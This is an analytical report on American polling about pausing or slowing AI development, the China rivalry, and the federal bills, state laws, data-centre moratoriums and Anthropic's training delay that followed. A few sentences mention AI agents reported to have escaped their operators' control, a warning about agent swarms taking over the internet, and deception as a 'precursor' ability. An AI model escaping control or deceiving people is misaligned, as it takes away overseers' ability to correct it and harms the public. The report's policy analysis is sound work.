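The number of options probably explains much of the gap between 68 and 30 percent, though the three September polls also had different samples and described the halt differently. Opinion didn't drop that far within a month. If a pollster offers only a pause, people who want slower development have to say yes to it or appear satisfied with the current pace. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, and more people chose it than any other option. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) similarly reports, from the network's own September poll, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

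Quinnipiac asked only about companies in the United States, so its question is also the closest of these to one about halting alone. A respondent who chose "stop" may still have assumed that China would stop too.

#### Whether AI is moving too fast

The simplest poll questions are only about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research center NORC conducted in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

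*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent of respondents in 2023 called AI development too fast, 15 points fewer than in the 2026 poll. But 19 percent of the 2023 respondents were uncertain, while almost everyone in the 2026 poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was about 60 percent in 2023 and 65 percent in 2026. Much of the apparent increase may therefore come from people who had been unsure, or from a difference in how easily the two surveys let people say they were unsure.

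Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want safety tests, higher taxes on data centers or a complete halt. The question measures discomfort with the pace, not what respondents would give up to slow it.

### Polls that name a drawback

Pollsters have also asked whether people would still want restraint if it slowed American AI or helped a rival. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, surveyed 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The pollsters told respondents that a careful approach would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could have chosen it because they worried about rivals.

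In 2025, Gallup asked about slower AI development in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. The result is more believable because the sponsor had no obvious interest in finding so much support for caution.

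In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten favored a careful approach to AI development to manage potential risks to the United States, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In another Fox News poll in May 2026, most voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026).

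In April 2026, Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, but support was higher among Democrats and independents.

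Politico's September 2026 polling found that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, a finding quoted in Goddard (2026), *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. But they split on whether the country could accept slowing down and potentially falling behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead over China and other countries.

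| Poll | What restraint meant | Drawback or alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A careful, controlled approach | Not racing to be first | 75% for restraint in each party |
| Gallup, 2025 | Maintaining safety rules | Slower development | 80% for restraint, 9% against |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach | Rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 for restraint, 2 in 10 against |
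| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Possibly losing the lead to China | Majority for restraint |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards for companies | Slower development | 86% for restraint, 9% against |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down | Potentially falling behind | Split |

#### How much the questions ask people to give up

"Restraint" means something different in almost every row, but never a halt. A company can meet independent safety standards and still train its next model. It can take a "careful approach" without changing anything, since no developer would call its own approach careless. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, so people who wanted no change could choose the cautious answer.

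The drawbacks mentioned in the questions also vary. "More slowly" in Gallup's question means more slowly than without the rules, which isn't necessarily more slowly than China. In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 percent must therefore have wanted both the rules and the lead, and Gallup didn't ask them to give up the lead. They may have thought the country was strong enough to have both, or that safe systems would win more customers.

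The Fox News question has a similar weakness. A voter who badly wants to stay ahead of China but thinks rushing would cause accidents would choose the careful approach. So the two in ten who chose rapid advancement are only the people who put speed first, not everyone who would object to falling behind.

The Change Research and Politico polls come closest to measuring support for a halt when rivals continue, because both raised the possibility of falling behind. Change Research found a majority for stricter rules, while Politico found a split on slowing down. Perhaps people will risk the lead for rules but hesitate to risk it for slower development. But Change Research surveyed registered voters in April, and Politico surveyed adults in September, after months of news about AI agents that had escaped their operators' control. Nobody has established which of these differences explains the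 results.

Naming China may also reduce Republican support. In March 2025, Change Research asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities in every party were in favor. For an April 2026 question that mentioned losing the lead to China, Swartz reports only that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. A year of political argument about AI could equally explain the change.

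### Asking the same people again after raising the Chinese threat

America's New Majority Project, a polling project linked to former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked Americans the same question before and after they considered the possibility that China could lead the world in AI. The poll is undated but refers to a 2022 White House document.

| | Before considering China | After considering China |
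|---|---|---|
| Prefer policies that limit rapid AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Prefer policies that allow AI development as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Neither | 15% | 17% |

Assuming no one became more supportive of limits after considering China, 50 percent of respondents supported limits both before and after, and 16 percent withdrew their support, so about three-quarters of the original supporters kept their view. The sponsor stressed the Chinese threat, but more people still supported limits than opposed them.

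This poll had no comparison group, so some of the 16-point drop may come from respondents answering twice, although a wish to appear consistent would have made the drop smaller. The pollsters probably made it larger by referring to the "Chinese Communist Party," a more alarming name than "China." In the same poll, 43 percent agreed that the party's leadership in AI was a greater safety risk than rapid development at home.

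Opposition to AI weapons fell by the same number of points in Gallup's 2025 survey, but a third of opponents changed their answer, compared with a quarter of the people who supported limits on AI. This difference would make sense if people consider a rival's weapons a more direct threat than its chatbots and research tools.

The same poll suggests why it would be hard to win support for a joint halt. Seventy-four percent of Americans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, and only 4 percent trusted it a great deal. In 1957, most Minnesotans had similar doubts about the Soviet Union. People with such doubts may expect a joint halt to become unilateral. They can still support an agreement with strict inspections, as many Americans did for the nuclear freeze. But a poll question about a "worldwide pause" that doesn't specify who would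 check compliance doesn't show whether they would accept weaker inspections or none.

### The 2018 experiment on arms-race messages

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe on how arguments about a race with China affect American opinion. The survey collected 2,387 responses in 2018 and matched them down to a sample of 2,000, according to AI Impacts.

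All respondents read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an arms race in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. One group read nothing more. The other three groups each read a short news article:

- The first article urged the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
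- The second warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then gave their opinion of two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. Cooperation could mean joint research or common safety standards.

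On average, Americans weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so people who wanted to cooperate with China were about as likely as others to want to compete with it. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that many people didn't see a conflict between the two policies.

The articles mostly had little effect. The exception was the warning that quoted Musk, which reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. People who read it were also more likely to see the two policies as alternatives.

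This result could be due to chance. With three articles and two statements, there were six possible effects, and even if none of the articles had worked, at least one effect would appear statistically significant about a quarter of the time. The Hawking article gave a similar warning without the same result. Musk may have been more persuasive, the appeal to common humanity may have distracted from the danger, or the difference may be chance.

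Everyone in the experiment, including the group that read no article, had just learned about an arms race with China. The experiment therefore compares arguments about a known rival and can't show whether mentioning China weakens support for restraint, even though the article about staying ahead changed little. Neither statement proposed a halt.

It does show that news of a race can increase support for restraint as well as reduce it. A politician can cite China's progress as a reason to accelerate, and an opponent can cite it as a reason to negotiate. In the two-country payoff model, the first politician emphasizes r, the loss from falling behind, and the second emphasizes s, the harm both countries suffer.

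Respondents weren't confident that negotiation would work. Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on particular problems. The average estimate was 48 percent for making AI systems follow human values and 40 percent for preventing surveillance that violates privacy.

### How much Americans want to lead

The threat of losing the AI lead to China could affect Americans' support for a halt, because most of them think American leadership in AI is important. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72 percent rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent rated it 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). Concern about China becoming the world leader was almost identical, with 72 percent at 6 or more and 38 percent at 10.

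In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI. This is lower than RAND's 72 percent mainly because it excludes the 34 percent who called leadership somewhat important. Including them brings Pew's total to 77 percent. In both surveys, most people wanted the United States to lead, but fewer than half felt strongly about it.

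RAND's survey doesn't support its conclusion that Americans consider winning the AI race a top national priority, because respondents could rate many goals 10 out of 10 and weren't asked to compare leadership with safety. AP-NORC asked adults how important several goals were for the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten considered keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said this of protecting workers. About half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

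In Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute, 60 percent considered competing with other countries a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts. But 83 percent said the same of curing diseases, and competition ranked sixth among the seven benefits rated. For superhuman AI, 59 percent considered competition a good reason, but 64 percent wanted it developed either never or only after developers had confirmed it was safe, so at least 23 percent must have held both views.

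Republicans and older people care most about leading in AI. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans called it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. So did 56 percent of people aged 65 and over, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. An argument about China should therefore reduce support for a halt most among older Republicans, though it would take an experiment to be sure.

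RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. It suggests that many of them want AI's benefits and that fear of China comes from a broader view of that country. If so, evidence that a halt would leave the United States safe from China might not satisfy people who simply want their country to have the best AI.

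#### Who people think is ahead

Poll questions about losing the AI lead to China presuppose that the United States is ahead. In Pew's survey, only 12 percent of Americans thought it was, while 36 percent thought China was ahead, 18 percent considered the two about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure.

Many respondents to Change Research's question may therefore have believed their country had already lost the lead. For them, "potentially ceding the lead" would hardly count as a drawback, so the majority for stricter rules might partly reflect that belief. Others who thought China was ahead might have been more reluctant to accept rules, because any delay would make it harder to catch up. Pollsters could examine both effects by asking who is ahead before asking about the rules.

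The same confusion appeared in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey. Of the people who rated American AI research, 46 percent considered it above average or the best in the world, and 52 percent of those who rated Chinese research said the same of China's.

#### Slowing China as well

Some Americans want to restrain China too, which avoids the choice between restraint and leadership. Change Research found in March 2025 that a majority supported both maintaining the American lead and slowing China's development of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 survey, 50 percent wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and testing to stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Another 23 percent wanted the United States to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China.

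The first option is a joint halt that the leading country would impose on the others. It appeals both to people who want safety and to people who distrust China, but it requires the United States to have the power to stop China's developers. Export restrictions on computer chips can slow them but not stop them. Polls that offer this option therefore measure what people would want if their government had more power over China than it does.

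Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, told TIME in 2024 that people did not see stopping AI development as an option and wanted something between a halt and complete freedom for the industry. The 2026 Quinnipiac result suggests this is still the most common view, although nearly a third of Americans now want development to stop.

### China and other countries

A joint halt would also affect people in China, but much less polling is available there. In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, Chinese respondents had no clear preference for safety over innovation, but none of the plans the respondents compared included a halt.

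Chinese respondents are more enthusiastic about AI in general than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. People who see mostly benefits have less reason to want a halt, whatever their rival does.

Ipsos surveys people online and warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population. Respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. The World Bank's climate poll got near-unanimous answers in China, which suggests that surveys there may miss some disagreement. Even an accurate poll would be a weaker guide to policy in China than in a country where voters can replace their leaders.

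YouGov found in January 2025 that 60 percent of British adults supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, paid for the survey. The United States and China would both remain ahead if Britain alone halted. Britain would therefore lose less influence over the race by halting than the United States would, but it would also do less to reduce the danger. YouGov didn't ask respondents to consider either point.

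### How much support is unconditional

None of these figures comes from a question about the US maintaining a halt while China continues. None of the pollsters is known to have told a random half of respondents that China would continue, so the evidence allows only a rough estimate.

One way to estimate support for a halt if rivals continue is to take support when the question names no rival, then reduce it in proportion to the drop in similar polls when rivals were mentioned. When America's New Majority Project raised the Chinese threat, support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent, or to 76 percent of its original level. Opposition to AI weapons fell from 48 to 32 percent when other nations had them, or to 67 percent of its original level. The table applies both reductions to three of the polls.

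| Starting figure | After the reduction seen for limits on AI | After the reduction seen for AI weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (yes-or-no question, Verasight) | 51% | 45% |
| 48% (pause or continue, Politico) | 36% | 32% |
| 30% (four options, Quinnipiac) | 23% | 20% |

On these assumptions, between a fifth and a half of Americans would support a halt unconditionally. The range is wide mostly because the starting figure varies, so how pollsters present the alternatives to a halt may matter more than whether they mention China.

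The true figure could fall outside this range. A country that stops loses ground faster than one that merely limits development, so news that China was continuing might reduce support for a halt more than support for limits. But some respondents in the original polls probably assumed that China would continue. Their answers already reflected any doubts this raised, so the reduction counts those doubts twice. Alarm about AI has also grown since the poll by America's New Majority Project, and people who think a technology could kill everyone may care less about who builds it first.

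The lower half of the range is a more plausible estimate of support in a real policy debate, because voters would hear about alternatives such as safety standards and slower development. Perhaps a quarter to a third of the public would then support an American halt unconditionally. Unconditional support for stricter rules is much broader. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 50 percent supported them after considering the Chinese threat, and in Change Research's poll a majority did even when the question mentioned losing the lead.

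## What majorities for slowing AI have changed in law and company policy

Large majorities of Americans want stricter rules for AI, and perhaps a quarter to a third would support an American halt even if China continued. By December 2026, Congress had enacted neither. The limits with legal force were mainly state transparency laws and local halts on building data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. One leading AI company had also postponed a training run.

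### The bill to pause advanced AI

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced that they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They unveiled it on September 23.

The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty,"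 which usually means the government dissolves them.

The pause has no fixed length. A slow department could extend it for years, and a president who disliked it could end it early by approving weak rules.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and it may cover more than superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers would call a system that only matches people artificial general intelligence. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or helping to design biological weapons. A strict regulator might conclude that some existing models already fall under the ban.

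The pause would be unilateral, because it would begin without waiting for China. The bill also tells the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Sanders compared this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). But that treaty limited both countries from the start, so it is a better precedent for the bill's diplomacy than for its domestic pause.

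Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its own safety commitments based on its tolerance for risk. His reply is a good argument against relying on voluntary restraint, but it doesn't address the objection about China.

Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Some people who want AI limits did not, including Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI. He praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach." He had earlier called for a verifiable deal between President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

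Sanders and Casar introduced the bill as H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, according to *Congress*, a Food & Water Watch petition supporting it. The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. A week before the unveiling, Everett and Gold (2026) had already described the chance to act before the midterm elections as essentially gone in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after January 3, 2027.

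### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda on its first day in power (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*).

Other prominent Democrats had more modest plans. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, lists bills to protect consumers from electricity costs, require independent tests of advanced models and clarify when companies are liable for harm. Senator Chuck Schumer, the likely majority leader, named energy costs among his priorities. Democrats were also divided before the election. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports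 that a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft on AI in June.

Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes even for testing rules. They could instead attach AI rules to a bill that must pass every year, as Congress did in 1992 when it used a spending bill to halt nuclear tests. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that legislation was much more likely than people expected, partly because a crisis could overcome the president's opposition.

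Mills's argument is more persuasive for testing and liability than for a halt, because a president can accept a testing requirement and still say the country is racing to stay ahead.

### Other federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed a wide range of other measures, as the table shows.

| Bill | Main effect | Would it stop work? | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced AI, ban on superintelligence | Yes | Introduced in both chambers, 2026 |
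| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | No new AI data centers until Congress passes a safety law | Yes, construction | Announced in 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal evaluation of advanced models | It could delay a release | Senate committee, September 2025 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Voluntary guidelines for using AI agents | No | Introduced in the House, September 2026 |
| American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act | Five-year block on many state and local AI rules | No, it would remove limits | House subcommittee, December 2025 |

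The Risk Evaluation Act has sponsors from both parties. A company that broke it would pay at least $1 million per day of violation, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, sponsored the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidance for companies (Common Dreams).

Most of these bills respond to public concern in some way, but support for doing something about AI is spread across proposals that have little in common. Nix (2026) reports in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* that lawmakers were under growing pressure but agreed little on what to do.

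### Trump's case against slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down together. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security.

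Trump argues that a country that slows down alone will fall behind, which is often true. He also argues that the winner gains so much that the technology's danger hardly matters. In the two-country payoff model, he treats r, the loss from falling behind, as enormous and s, the harm that reaches both countries, as close to zero. He told a conference that robots were "not going to be taking over the world." Someone who agrees with him about China but takes that danger seriously would reject a unilateral halt and still have a strong reason to negotiate a joint one.

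The Trump administration has nonetheless imposed the clearest binding limit on advanced AI models so far. In June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control laws because the country had no safety law written for AI (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The same month, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models.

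The ban shows that a president can stop an American AI model quickly without help from Congress. It didn't come from a public campaign for a halt, and it ended within weeks.

### Opposition to data centers

Public opposition has had more effect on AI data centers. In a survey of 1,000 Americans published in September 2026, 65 percent opposed building an AI data center in their community, 11 percent supported it and 24 percent did neither, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Nearly half were strongly opposed. Even Republicans opposed it by 52 to 18 percent.

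The researchers also asked people to explain their answers in their own words and used AI to sort the replies. Of the reasons given, 28 percent concerned the environment or natural resources, 15 percent land use and local disruption, and 10 percent electricity bills and other costs. Only 13 percent expressed general distrust of AI or the industry, so many respondents may accept data centers somewhere else. The few supporters mentioned jobs, and some mentioned competition with China.

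The rival here is the next county, which would get some tax revenue along with the noise and the demand for water. Most of the harm is local, as Europeans believed it was with genetically modified crops, so residents have little reason to make their opposition depend on whether the next county also refuses.

#### Local and state halts

In August 2025, the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers after residents protested against a large project whose future user was secret. Madison, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year halt in January 2026. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Tom's Hardware reported that data centers were on the ballot in several places on November 3 and that most voters there opposed them.

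A local moratorium is legally binding, but it usually applies only to new applications within the city or county, and only while officials write zoning rules. Courts tend to accept temporary moratoriums. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

Permanent refusals are riskier. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a data center planned for OpenAI and the software company Oracle. The developer sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township, which has a few thousand people, could hardly afford a long case. It settled within weeks, and the project went ahead.

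#### Whether they slow AI or move it

A developer can train a model far from the people who will use it, so it can usually respond to a local halt by building elsewhere, as long as it finds land, electricity and a government that will approve the project. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of a planned data center. Annexation would have given the project access to city water. The developer kept the site, which was outside city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needed much less water. State regulators approved the project's electricity contract that December.

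Opponents blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. By comparison, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone planned to invest about $320 billion in 2025, much of it in data centers. Because moving a project takes time, local opposition was probably raising costs and delaying some computing power, but it was far from halting the industry.

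The effect could grow if the places with spare electricity began to refuse data centers at the same time. Even then, a shortage of data centers would restrict harmless uses of AI as well as dangerous ones, and a company could give its most advanced models priority on the computers it had.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national version, which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes a safety law. To slow rivals as well, the bill would restrict chip exports to countries without similar protections. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, cites the heads of leading AI companies as supporters of slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing, and Amodei had said much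 the same about other countries. Both men were describing a joint pause, which the bill could not guarantee.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with stronger limits on AI models. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

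A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In September 2026 Newsom also ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, Cappelletti reported.

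New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

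SB 53 and the RAISE Act have full legal force, but neither limits AI development. A company can publish a safety plan, follow it and still train its next model as fast as it likes. The laws do give governments and the public information that might later justify a stronger rule.

Members of Congress have tried to remove even these requirements. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that ban on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1, after governors and state officials from both parties objected. A narrower bill, H.R. 5388, would block many state and local AI rules for five years. It had no cosponsors and was last listed in a House subcommittee, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 5388*.

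In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration considered burdensome. His main argument was that American companies could not beat their rivals if they had to follow 50 different sets of rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

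The order also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules but mostly leave states in control of data centers. Local halts on data center construction may therefore be less likely to be overridden than state rules for AI models are, or than Maui's moratorium on genetically modified crops was.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. He said the company would use the time to improve security and its models' alignment, which is how reliably they do what people intend. No particular incident prompted the decision.

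Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Its smaller-scale research continues.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. An effect this small is plausible because the decision applies to only one company, its researchers can keep running smaller experiments while they wait, and the most dangerous system might come from a competitor anyway.

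The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic might do with the time. Six weeks of security work could prevent a rival from stealing a model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive at nearly the same time. The delay could also make it easier for other companies to hold back. Neither effect had appeared by early December, and a forecast of dates would not capture the first.

This restraint is hard to credit to public opinion. Amodei gave technical reasons, and Anthropic can end the delay whenever it wants. In September he had said that voluntary action by one company would not be enough, and had asked for democratic governments to coordinate standards and for negotiations with countries such as China.

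Critics of that earlier appeal suspected other motives. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said the companies could slow down without anyone's permission and that they feared lawsuits over damaging cyberattacks. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest the real reason could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money. A company can have both financial and safety reasons to slow down, but if money is the main reason, the restraint will probably end when the company's finances improve.

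### Why large majorities have changed so little

#### AI is a low priority for most voters

Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI ranked last among 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast. The poll was for an organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI regulation. He had reason to hope for a higher ranking, which makes the result more convincing.

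AI was reported to be a major issue in the midterms, but much of that attention went to data centers, which voters could connect to their electricity bills, water and farmland. Someone who worries about those things may well rank the cost of living first and AI last. Schumer's emphasis on energy costs suggests that politicians noticed the difference between these concerns and worry about AI itself.

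A government can halt a technology even when voters give the issue low priority. Nuclear testing was a low priority for most Americans in 1959, and four years later the Senate approved a test ban treaty. But the president was asking for that treaty. When a president opposes a halt, its supporters need voters who will punish him for it, and few voters rank AI high enough among their priorities to do that.

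#### The industry spends heavily on elections

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Its first target was Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress and lost.

Bores's defeat is weak evidence of the spending's influence, because he had several opponents and might have lost anyway. Supporters of AI safeguards also received money, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to one group. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after calling for an independent agency with power to police AI developers. The spending against Bores may have more influence on legislators who haven't taken a position yet and want to avoid becoming the next target, but that effect is hard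 to measure when bills never come to a vote.

#### People doubt that the government will handle AI well

In the UMass survey, 57 percent said Trump had handled AI poorly and 23 percent said he had handled it well. A Reuters poll published in October found that most voters thought neither his administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 47 percent of Americans had little or no trust in their country to regulate AI effectively, while 44 percent had at least some.

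People who think the government is neglecting AI may vote for someone who promises to act, and the result in November may partly reflect that. But the Sanders-Casar bill would give great power to a new federal department whose head the president would choose, and a voter who wants a pause may not want this president to control it. The evidence about Democrats is weaker, since Republicans held Congress and the White House at the time of the polling.

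#### The argument about China covers more than it should

Cappelletti writes that the prospect of slowing down while China continues has been one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions. This probably explains why so few politicians support a unilateral halt, but it doesn't explain well why milder measures have failed. Superville and Tang point out that even narrow attempts to regulate AI have collapsed over the years, although a duty to report accidents or test a finished model would hardly give China the lead.

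Congress passed few rules for social media companies either, when far fewer people described the industry as a race with China. A general reluctance to regulate technology companies therefore seems to have had a large effect, separate from concern about rivals. People who are reluctant to regulate can now cite those rivals as a more respectable reason, much as coal companies could cite other countries' emissions.

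#### Delays of several years are normal

Pollsters first asked Americans about pausing AI in April 2023. Gilens and Page checked whether a policy was adopted within four years of a poll, and by that standard it is slightly too early to say that the majority for a pause has failed. A majority already supported a joint halt to nuclear tests in 1955, eight years before the first treaty.

Some of the usual early steps have happened. Both chambers of Congress have a bill, two large states have laws that could become stricter, and Democrats will control the committees that can call AI executives to testify. On this view, the new Congress is the first real test of whether public majorities for slowing AI affect policy.

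Delay is a bigger problem if the technology changes quickly. Sanders and Casar published their bill less than two weeks after Amodei warned about what AI might be able to do within six to 12 months. If he is right, Congress could be years late even if it acts as fast as it did on nuclear tests.
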